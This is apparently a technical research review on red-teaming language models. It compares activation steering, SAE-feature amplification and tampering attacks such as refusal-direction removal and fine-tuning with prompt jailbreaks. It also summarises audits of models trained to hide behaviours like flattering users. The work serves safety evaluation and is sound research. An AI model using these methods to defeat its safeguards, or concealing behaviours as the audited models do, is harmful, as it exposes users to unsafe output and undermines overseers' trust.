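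On HarmBench, masking raised the refusal rate from 48.67 to 49.12 percent with learned choice and from 45.35 to 46.96 percent with random choice. The 0.45-point gain with learned choice is less than the standard deviation of 1.59 points over three runs, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain with random choice is larger, but the paper gives no spread for it. Masking helped more on the bias test BBQ, where the score with learned choice rose from 62.55 to 65.86 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.03 points. These scores measure success, so they don't show whether masking made the choices more diverse.

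Masking could also hide the failures a red-teamer most wants to find. Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusal with a "brand identity" feature, which a harmful request might never activate. The policy could not choose that feature unless it was in the starting set or became active during the answer.

In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues relaxed the mask, let the policy choose several features at once and made it explore more. Refusals on HarmBench rose by an average of 4.2 points across three runs, with gains ranging from 2.9 to 5.4 points. This suggests the original policy had missed something useful. However, amplifying more features per token also makes the intervention stronger, so the gain may not come from greater variety.

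### Do 19 features mean collapse?

Cho and colleagues report the entropy of the policy's choices over the whole dictionary. Exponentiating it gives the effective number of features, the number of equally used features that would have the same entropy. A policy that uses four features equally has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39 and an effective number of 4. If it instead chooses one of the four 97 percent of the time and the other three 1 percent each, the effective number is about 1.2.

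| Task | Answer length (tokens) | Entropy | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 32 | 2.938 | 19 |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous) | 32 | 4.757 | 116 |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 1 | 5.476 | 239 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | up to 1,024 | 6.695 | 810 |

The policy used the equivalent of 19 features on HarmBench, about 0.1 percent of the dictionary. It used far more on MMLU-Pro, where it makes only one choice per question, so short answers don't explain the low number. XSTest has the same answer length as HarmBench and uses the same refusal classifier, yet the policy there used the equivalent of six times as many features. The policies act at different layers, which may account for some of the difference. These numbers assume natural logarithms.

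Cho and colleagues interpret the low number as a sign that a few powerful features are enough for refusal. They support this with an impact score, the share of a feature's uses in which steering changed the outcome. The score was 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.36 on XSTest, but it counts changes for the worse as well as for the better. They also say that the HarmBench policy needs more varied choices, which fits poorly with 19 features being enough.

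Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recurs across 11 kinds of refusal, so concentrating on a few features may be effective for a policy rewarded for refusing. But random features achieved about half of the learned policy's gain on HarmBench, so useful features are probably not limited to those 19, though the uncertain baseline makes this weak evidence.

A more direct test would ban the 19 or so most-used features and train the policy again. If a new set worked equally well, the original policy had collapsed onto one of several solutions. If performance fell sharply and stayed low over several runs, the mechanism would appear to be concentrated in the banned features, at least within that dictionary. The test would need more requests than the current benchmark, because the policy's advantage over simple rules is small compared with the noise.

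Most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B weakened refusal at least once. If a red-teaming policy rewarded for compliance used only 19 features on that model, collapse would therefore be the more likely explanation.

### Searching without a judge

A search can also look for anything that strongly changes the model, and leave it to people to decide afterwards which changes are failures. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector v at an early layer and adjust it by gradient ascent:

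maximise the change in activations at a later layer,
subject to: v has a fixed length, and v is perpendicular to the vectors already found

The search needs no judge, no examples of harmful answers and no named concept. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and requiring the vectors to be perpendicular keeps the search from returning the same one twice.

Mack and Turner suggest that this works because networks are fairly stable under random noise. In their experience, adding a random vector of the same length usually just rephrases the model's answer, so a vector with an unusually large effect probably lies along a direction that later layers use. Korznikov and colleagues later measured a low success rate for random directions, which is consistent with this explanation, although some of those directions did defeat refusal. As with other steering, the vector has to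 be the right length.

Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, using a single harmful request. Most only made the model refuse in different words. Two made it treat the request as part of a fictional game, and two made it comply in earnest. So requiring the vectors to be perpendicular didn't prevent most of them from producing the same behaviour.

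A later method, *Deep causal transcoding*, fits a small network to the way ten or more layers respond to interventions and takes many steering vectors from its weights. But a search can find more vectors without finding more kinds of failure. Mack reports that a newer training algorithm, given ten or more prompts, tends to find many vectors for the most prominent concept in those prompts. When the prompts are harmful requests, these vectors bypass refusal.

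*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a search that rewards changes in the model's output instead of its later activations. The first version produced gibberish, because spreading probability evenly over all words is an easy way to differ from the original model. With an added term that favours confident predictions, 5 of 20 runs gave vectors that reproduced the learned behaviour well. They included vectors for asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. The results are varied, but few concern safeguards, and somebody still has to sort through them.

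### Different features, same failure

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. Suppose a model stops refusing when an activation moves far enough along d = (0.71, 0.71). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a component of 0.71 along d, so adding either one may stop the refusals. At most 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions can have a cosine of c or more with any given direction, so for c = 0.3 the limit is 11.

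Non-linear processing in later layers can create many more duplicates. The two vectors that made the Qwen model actually comply were perpendicular, but the changes they caused at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, or 0.87 when measured at the end of the prompt. On a smaller Qwen model, gradient descent can produce hundreds of perpendicular vectors that all make the model answer in programming code, although they must be much longer than the original vector.

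Counting distinct features or directions can greatly overstate how many failures a search has found. A better measure is how much the interventions differ in their effects on later activations. Zhao and colleagues identified separate harmfulness and refusal signals, which could also help, since two features that suppress only the refusal signal probably exploit the same weakness.

Diversity can also mean variety in the resulting behaviour, such as which requests the model answers and how. This kind of diversity matters most for estimating harm, but two interventions may produce the same answers through different mechanisms and so might need separate repairs. Automated measures of behavioural diversity can also mislead. One commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* measured how varied the steered outputs of a small Llama model were, using sentence embeddings,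 which represent the meaning of a text as a vector. Measured variety fell once steering became too strong, because the model began to repeat itself and repetitive outputs scored as similar. Gibberish that isn't repetitive could score as highly diverse, so any such measure needs a separate check on coherence.

Rewarding one kind of variety doesn't guarantee another. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards an attacker for drawing varied responses from the target model. The attacker's prompts were less varied than with a direct novelty reward, apparently because it kept returning to prompts it already knew. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) store explanations of why attacks on AI agents succeed instead of the attacks themselves, and their 117 explanations fall into only eight families.

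For a developer who wants to repair a safeguard, the most useful search seems to be one that finds interventions with different mechanisms. When testing each intervention, the search could hold the activation along the known refusal direction at its normal value in every layer after the one where it intervenes. An intervention that works only by suppressing that direction would then fail and earn no reward. Any that still succeeded would have to work at least partly through another mechanism, whether or not its feature looked new.

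## Do internal attacks predict failures that prompt testing misses?

The developer of a closed model has little reason to run an internal search unless the results help predict how the model will respond to prompts. Che and colleagues provide the main evidence that internal attacks can do this. Their evidence is fairly good for suppressed knowledge in one family of models and much weaker for refusal, and they did not test named features.

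### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used existing prompt attacks as stand-ins for future ones, which can't be tested yet. They kept these attacks out of the models' training, then checked whether the models that did badly under tampering also did badly under the prompt attacks.

Most of the experiment concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, in this case hazardous biology. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B and saved the model at eight stages of each training run. They added one publicly released model, for a total of 65. The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

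Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Of the six tampering attacks, two added an optimised perturbation to the activations, one at the input and one at a later layer. The other four changed the weights. One deleted the least important weights, one fine-tuned the model briefly on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original model and four of the eight methods.

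| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering restored most of the lost score for seven of the eight methods. The exception was tamper attack resistance, which had also badly damaged the model's fluency. For six methods, a single step of fine-tuning restored more than 25 points, so the knowledge had probably survived unlearning.

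### Correlation, conservative estimates and stress tests

A tampering attack can track prompt attacks without being stronger than them, and it can be stronger without tracking them. Suppose four models have these success rates, in percent:

| Model | Prompt attack | Tampering attack X | Tampering attack Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 85 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 80 |

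Correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Attack X has a correlation of 1 with the prompt attack, so a tester who knew the pattern could predict every prompt result exactly by adding 20 to X's result. A tester who used X's results without adding 20 would think each model safer than it is.

Attack Y gives a conservative estimate for each of the four models, meaning that the tampering result is at least as bad as the prompt result. However, its correlation with the prompt attack is 0, so it doesn't show which model is most vulnerable to prompts.

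Che and colleagues also use an engineering analogy to explain why a conservative estimate should hold. A floor that can hold five tonnes can hold one, because the larger load includes the smaller. Fine-tuning a model does not include prompting it in the same sense. The analogy is a good reason to try tampering, but only measurement can show whether tampering results exceed those from prompting.

The reasoning does hold for one kind of internal attack, in which the attacker can freely set the vectors that enter the first layer. Changing a word in a prompt changes those vectors, so this attack could reproduce any prompt of the same length. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst prompt of that length, although a search may not find it. Che and colleagues limited the size of their perturbations, which weakens the guarantee. Amplifying a single SAE feature comes with no such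 guarantee. A separate problem is that prompts may not be able to produce the resulting activations.

A theoretical result also suggests that perturbations of a model's input vectors and adversarial prompts exploit some of the same weaknesses. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies models trained to withstand such perturbations. For a simplified, linear transformer, it proves an upper bound on the errors that adversarial prompts can cause, and the bound falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. The result doesn't give a way to predict one kind of failure from the other.

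### Which attacks predicted the prompt results?

Success rates for both activation attacks, for deleting weights, and for fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated positively with success rates for the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology gave the conservative estimates. The better of the two biology attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The attacks that best predicted the prompt results were therefore different from the attacks that gave a reliable upper estimate. For the best version from each of the eight methods, the published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.4 between the gains from the best prompt attack and those from the best tampering attack. With eight models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

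The estimates were also very loose. For representation rerouting, the method that best balanced unlearning with general ability, the strongest prompt attack raised the score by 2 points, while the strongest tampering attack raised it by 40. A developer who relied on the tampering figure would conclude that unlearning had achieved almost nothing, even though it had stopped all five prompt attacks.

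A stricter test used attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers could not see. Biology fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations weakened, and only those for deleting weights and for fine-tuning on unrelated text remained clear. The activation attacks, which are the closest to steering, lost most of their predictive value. Tampering results on the original questions also poorly predicted performance on the Institute's separate test of biological knowledge.

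Che and colleagues then used the results of four attacks to try to predict the worst result that any prompt attack achieved on each model. The correlation (r) was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some could be tampering attacks, which means the predictions explained about 59 and 69 percent of the variation, respectively.

Part of that gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. Both figures are for the best set of four attacks, and there are only 5 ways to pick four from the five prompt attacks available as inputs, but 330 ways to pick four from all eleven attacks. The larger pool includes every set in the smaller one, so its best result could not have been worse. Che and colleagues think the test understates the value of tampering, because the prompt attacks they used resemble one another and future ones may not. That is plausible, but their data cannot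 confirm it. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions when they predicted the average prompt attack instead of the worst one.

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns shared by all 11 attacks, using principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying scores whose weighted combinations reproduce most of the differences between models. Three scores accounted for 89 percent of the variation, which they take as a sign that the attacks work through related mechanisms. However, some of the shared variation could reflect how far unlearning had progressed in each version. The attacks with the largest effects also count most in this analysis, and the first score mainly separated biology fine-tuning from everything else.

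### Weaker evidence for refusal

The refusal experiment used nine variants of Llama 3 8B. Their developers had trained eight to refuse robustly and one to answer everything. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small sample. With nine independent models and no real relationship, a correlation stronger than 0.67 in either direction would appear by chance about one time in 20, so only a very strong relationship would have stood out.

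Fine-tuning on harmful examples did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, and the ninth already answered everything. But a private multi-turn prompt attack from the company Haize Labs tended to match or beat the tampering attacks. Tampering results correlated with the results of this attack, so they may be useful for comparing models, but they were not an upper bound on its success.

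The same problem affects the removal of a named direction, such as the refusal direction. In Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B with the default system prompt, removing the refusal direction succeeded only about one eighth as often as a prompt search. A developer who treated removal as the worst case would have badly underestimated the risk. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts reduce activation along this direction and infers that removing it simulates the worst-case impact of a jailbreak, but the Llama 2 result contradicts this as a general rule.

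These experiments did not test the kind of intervention that an SAE search produces. The activation attacks used gradients to find the most effective perturbation, limited only by size. A search restricted to an SAE's dictionary has far fewer options and will often find weaker attacks, so its results are less likely to be conservative. They could still correlate with the results of prompt testing.

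### Sixty-five versions of one model

Almost all of the 65 unlearned models come from eight training runs, and successive versions from one run resemble each other, so the models are not independent cases. With 65 independent models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than 0.24 about one time in 20. If the models amounted to only eight independent cases, that threshold would rise to 0.71. Che and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

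All of the models also share one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the pretraining run matters. They took models with one billion parameters from 25 collections of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per collection, and safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They recorded how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

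Pairs of models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The average was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Both models had the same most effective template, out of 91 jailbreak templates, in 67 percent of pairs from the same run but only 27 percent of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

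A relationship between tampering and prompt attacks within one pretraining run may therefore not hold in another. The 65 unlearned models probably differ more than the paired models of Chang and colleagues do, because they were made with eight unlearning methods. The largest models in the newer study are also much smaller than Llama 3 8B. Still, a test on ten unrelated models would be more informative here than one on another 65 versions of the same model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also supports this. Among 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models, jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models with similar internal representations.

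### Newer work

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on other model families. The closest is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine tampering attacks on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It did not test whether the results predict the success of prompt attacks, but its figures suggest that fine-tuning would be a poor predictor. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the strongest attack on each model of seven or eight billion parameters without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90, a range too narrow to show which models are most vulnerable to prompts.

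This also limits a proposal by Stephen Casper, one of the researchers on the original study. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), he argues that a closed model's resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. If fine-tuning is the strongest way to draw out a harmful capability, a model that withstands it should withstand prompts too. But the argument only helps developers whose models pass, because a model that fails might still withstand prompts. All 21 models in the benchmark failed badly under at least one attack.

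Activation attacks may be more useful for prediction because they are milder, which means results can differ more between models. Hossain and colleagues found that perturbing the internal representations of models with seven or eight billion parameters increased harmfulness comparatively little.

Other studies relate internal measurements to prompt attacks within a single model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave Llama 2 models different personas and found that the success of a prompt attack was related to the model's activation along the refusal direction. Paraphrases of the same persona produced similar activations, so the effect seems to depend on meaning more than on exact wording. Measuring this activation could help a developer identify risky system prompts for one model, but the study doesn't show that the measurement can rank different models.

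*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared ordinary and attacked versions of 30 prompts. One of four internal measures, the extent to which an attack rerouted the model's computation, correlated with attack success (r = 0.461), explaining about 21 percent of the variation. All four attempts to block attacks by intervening on selected features failed, so a measure that predicts whether an attack succeeds may not help developers find anything they can switch off to stop it.

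Li and colleagues combined steering with prompt attacks. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised compliance from 4 to 42 percent, and adding simple jailbreak wordings raised it to 80 percent. These figures measure how vulnerable the model is while it is being steered. Testing whether steering predicts prompt failures would require comparing several models to see whether those it weakens most are also the most vulnerable to prompts without steering.

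### Do internal tools add anything to prompting?

Even a strong correlation would be of little use if a few more prompts gave the same information. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. An internal tool can appear to reveal something when the tester could have learned it by asking the model. They put a limit on how much an internal result can improve a prediction:

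gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the internal result adds to the prompt results, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). If I is 0.02, accuracy can improve by at most 10 percentage points. If the internal result only repeats what the prompts showed, I and the gain in accuracy are both zero, no matter how well the internal result predicts on its own.

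Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, then had an AI agent predict new decisions from ten examples. When a model gave no explanation of its decisions, the agent was right 75.0 percent of the time with the examples alone, 74.9 percent when it also had SAE features, and 79.7 percent with the best gradient-based tool. When models explained themselves honestly, asking them for their reasons beat every internal tool. These experiments show that access to a model's internals can add nothing in a fair comparison, but they are weak evidence about steering attacks because they read features without amplifying them and did not involve refusal.

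In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) included steering in a similar comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best prompt-based tool, which used another model to generate varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Steering towards honesty lowered it to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

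Internal tools helped in some cases. On one group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For one version trained to oppose AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using SAE features. Two prompt-based tools found it in 15 of 16 runs, so better prompting would have revealed it without internal tools. On the models trained most thoroughly to hide their behaviour, the investigator performed slightly worse with the internal tools.

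### What a decisive experiment would measure

An experiment on named features would need about 29 models from separate pretraining runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation between feature attacks and prompt attacks, if the true correlation were 0.5. The models should vary in how well they refuse. Each would need its own SAE, which may be the main practical obstacle.

Researchers should measure the smallest steering strength at which the model complies with half of the requests while remaining coherent. Whether any feature can defeat refusal is a poor measure because the answer will often be yes. They should take the same measurement for random directions and for the refusal direction. If those directions predict prompt attacks as well as named features do, the named features add no predictive value.

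The prompt attacks must be new to everyone who designed the internal test. They should include multi-turn conversations, since one such attack did better against refusal than tampering did. Both kinds of search should have the same budget, and researchers should tune both on separate models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) similarly tunes its prompt-based and internal methods on a separate validation set. Researchers also need to check the judge's labels. The judge that Chang and colleagues used gave an average non-refusal rate of 53 percent, which fell to 28 percent after an audit of its labels.

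Ranking models would still not show whether internal search finds failures that prompt testing misses, so the experiment should follow individual requests. Suppose an extensive prompt search fails to make a model comply with 200 harmful requests, and a feature search then succeeds on 50 of them. The researchers next try new prompt attacks on all 200. If these succeed on 20 of the 50 and 15 of the other 150, the rates are 40 and 10 percent, and the feature search has identified requests that are four times as likely to fail under the new attacks. The experiment should also use the same amount of compute for more of the original prompt attacks, because they might have identified those requests equally well. If the new attacks instead succeed on about 17 percent of both groups, the internal failures do not help predict which requests prompts will break.

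## Can a prompt reach the states that steering creates?

Comparing many models can show whether those that fail under steering also tend to fail under prompts, but not whether a user can trigger a particular internal failure with prompts alone. For that, one has to ask whether the state that steering creates is prompt-reachable, meaning that some prompt produces it with no intervention. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly mild conditions, it almost never is. The proof shows much less about safeguards than it seems to.

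### Why steered states miss every prompt

A function is surjective if every output in its codomain has at least one input that produces it. Here the function maps a prompt to the model's activation at a given layer and token. If this function were surjective, every steered activation would have at least one prompt that produces it.

The argument against this starts from the fact that prompts can be listed one after another, because they are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, while activations vary continuously. If a model's activation were a single number, each prompt would mark a point on a line. Three prompts might give 1.2, 3.5 and 3.9. Mishra and colleagues call the stretches between such points "holes".

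Prompts miss almost every point on the line. We can cover the first point they reach with an interval of length 0.01, the second with one of length 0.005, and so on, halving the length each time. The lengths add up to at most 0.02, even if the list of prompts never ends, and starting with a shorter interval makes the total as small as we like. The points therefore have zero total length, so a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting one. Mathematicians say that the draw "almost surely" misses, meaning that a miss has probability one even though a hit, such as drawing exactly 3.5, is possible.

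This is enough for a random steering vector. One used in practice comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't random, and the proof has to rely on the randomness of the model's initial weights instead. Mishra and colleagues build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. That result holds for randomly drawn initial weights and still holds after a finite amount of training.

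For a steered prompt s and any other prompt s′, define the gap

g(Θ) = ‖natural activation for s′ − steered activation for s‖²

where Θ stands for all the weights. In models with smooth components, g belongs to a class of functions, called real-analytic, that are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. With a single weight θ, an example is g(θ) = (θ² − 1)², which is zero only at 1 and −1. A random draw misses both. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the gap isn't zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for difference-of-means vectors. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, ruling out a match for each pair rules it out for all of them.

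They also consider a vector chosen to make one steered activation equal the natural activation of another prompt. Subtracting the unsteered activation from the natural one gives such a vector, but the two sequences almost surely diverge again at the next token.

The proof assumes that, within each contrast set, no position has the same token in every prompt. This looks false for chat models, because their prompts all open with the same formatting tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel when one set's average is subtracted from the other's.

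Limited numerical precision is a more serious gap in the proof. An activation made up of 2,000 16-bit numbers can take 2^32,000 values, or about 10^9,633. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, which is more than the number of possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. The proof doesn't rule out a long prompt producing a steered activation in such a model. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover these effects, though their experiments gave similar results on a Llama model compressed to four-bit numbers.

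### Holes come from tokens

A model can reach states that no text prompt produces if an attacker can feed any vectors into its first layer, including vectors that belong to no token. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for nearly all settings of a GPT-style model's weights, such an attacker can produce any desired sequence of activations. The result also holds for the first few layers alone, so it covers a prompt's activations after steering at a middle layer.

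Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for such inputs on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Gradient descent found input vectors for all 45 target texts, 25 of which were strings of random words. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the theorem doesn't apply to typed prompts, and that an input may exist that no one can find. Feeding in arbitrary vectors normally requires control of the model, so people who can do it can usually steer the model too.

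### The search for matching prompts

Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that could produce steered states in three chat models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered by subtracting the refusal direction in one set of tests and adding an "evil" persona vector in the other, with ten prompts for each.

The main tool was an inversion method from Nikolaou and colleagues, which recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the activation there, and repeats this at each later position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, that takes at most two million checks.

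The method recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers kept the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it does without steering.

Failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it sounds. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the first position has just one natural state per vocabulary token, or perhaps 100,000 in total. By the theorem, a steered activation is almost certain not to match any of them exactly. The method also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so it could not find a prompt that reproduces the steered state after a long introduction.

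A second experiment removed the limit on length. The researchers began the prompt with up to 64 examples of a model complying, followed by the request, and compared the resulting activations with steered ones at the request and the reply. On the Llama model, prompts with 32 or 64 examples got past refusal more often, but the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. On the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

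Mishra and colleagues infer that the examples and the steering weaken refusal by different means. They may be right, but total distance is a poor test of it, because a long prompt changes an activation in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose the first number in an activation measures refusal and the second measures everything else:

| State | Activation | Distance from steered state |
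|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (5, 0) | 5.0 |
| Request, steered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Request after many examples | (1, 8) | 8.1 |

The examples have removed most of the refusal component, as steering did, yet the distance has grown. Measuring the component along the refusal direction would distinguish between the two explanations. Prompts can lower that component. Arditi and colleagues tested a nonsense suffix that did so.

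The evidence for the behavioural half of the result is also a little weak. The researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and one printed reply to a 64-example prompt answered a harmless misreading of the request.

### One hardened model

In a separate test with 572 harmful requests, Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-only attack. One of the models had gone through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed. The table gives compliance rates in percent, again counting any response without a refusal phrase as compliance.

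| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

On the six ordinary models in the full test, the text attack and steering both worked on at least 77 percent of requests, so a developer would reach much the same conclusion with either. On the hardened model, the safeguard would look perfect to a developer who ran only the text attack and nearly worthless to one who ran only steering.

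Mishra and colleagues take this as a warning that a model vulnerable to steering may not be vulnerable to prompts. But a single simple attack gives only a lower bound on how often prompts can succeed, and the true rate here was probably much higher. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that skilled people holding ordinary conversations got past a Llama 3 8B model hardened by the same method on 75.4 percent of 240 requests, compared with 10.0 percent for six automated attacks combined.

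The two hardened models may not have identical weights, and the requests and judging differed. Even so, the steering result looks like the better guide to what a determined user could do. This one case doesn't show that steering would have predicted the human successes in general, but it does mean that the 0 and 91 percent figures are bad evidence for treating steering failures as irrelevant to closed models.

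### Exact equality is the wrong standard

The theorem concerns exact equality, so it also applies to interventions that have almost no effect on the output. Adding one millionth of a steering vector to an activation almost surely creates a state that no prompt produces exactly, but the model will nearly always write the same reply. Being unreachable in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish changes that defeat a safeguard from changes as trivial as a rounding error.

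A range of activations leads to the same next token, so a prompt can produce the same output as steering without producing the same activations. Suppose a model complies whenever the refusal component of its activations is below 2. If steering lowers that component to 0 and a prompt lowers it to 1.4, the user gets an answer either way, even though the prompt never reaches the steered state. The theorem therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, in the caption of the opening figure of Mishra and colleagues' paper, that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

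Their own preliminary tests include a counterexample. They showed the small Llama model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones, so the same output can come from different internal states. Copying is useless as an attack because the user must already have the answer. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large families of different steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. There is therefore no single internal change that a prompt would have to imitate.

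How nearly a prompt can imitate steering remains open, and Mishra and colleagues list approximate closeness as future work. Some evidence comes from the opposite direction, where researchers start with a prompt and look for steering that has the same effect. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, do this for attention, the component that copies information between tokens. Attention computes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and the rest of the text has weight 3 and value 0. Adding a prompt token with weight 1 and value 6 gives

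(1 × 2 + 1 × 6 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 1.6

Steering can instead change the last token itself, to weight 2 and value 4:

(2 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 1.6

The steered token now serves the role of both. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists if steering can change how much attention a token receives without changing what it contributes. The match stays exact for some later tokens, and for the others the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set of tokens that match exactly. The match generally becomes less accurate as the added prompt gets longer.

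This result covers one layer with the rest of the context held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the equivalence holds for a whole model. It also doesn't solve the red-teamer's problem of finding a prompt that matches a given steering vector. Some vectors do imitate prompts, but the one a search returns may not.

Whether a prompt can reach a steered state probably depends on the form of the intervention. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of a prompt as a kind of steering and finds that popular steering methods reproduce it poorly. Steering comes closer when its strength varies from token to token depending on the activations, although changes along a single direction still cannot capture more complex instructions. An internal search restricted to this token-dependent steering might find fewer failures, but a larger share of them should resemble something a prompt can do.

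### Prompting and steering as changes of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ignore exact states and ask only how likely a behaviour becomes. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that a certain concept applies, such as a particular persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence. The two effects add up in the logarithm of the odds:

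log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting belief, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The parameters a, γ and α are fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent is below one, so each additional example has less effect.

Take b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the last term is √N. With no steering and no examples, the probability of the behaviour is about 0.25 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the log odds are zero, which takes 36 examples. Steering of strength 1 raises the starting log odds to −4, so 16 examples are enough. At strength 3, the model needs no examples. On this account, steering of strength 3 has the same effect as 36 examples, and a user who can write a long enough prompt can get the behaviour without intervening on the activations.

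Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism) and 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. Predicted probabilities correlated closely with actual ones (r = 0.98) at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the model to adopt a persona (r = 0.97). If this extended to safeguards, a tester could use steering and short prompts to estimate how long a prompt would have to be before the model stopped refusing.

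It is uncertain whether this result extends to harmful requests. Saying "yes" to a statement in a persona questionnaire is a much simpler behaviour than giving a detailed answer to a harmful request. The fit describes average behaviour over many prompts in models of seven to nine billion parameters, and it breaks down under strong steering. Steering had no clear effect on at least one other model. The concept also has only two values, whereas refusal has several partly separate mechanisms.

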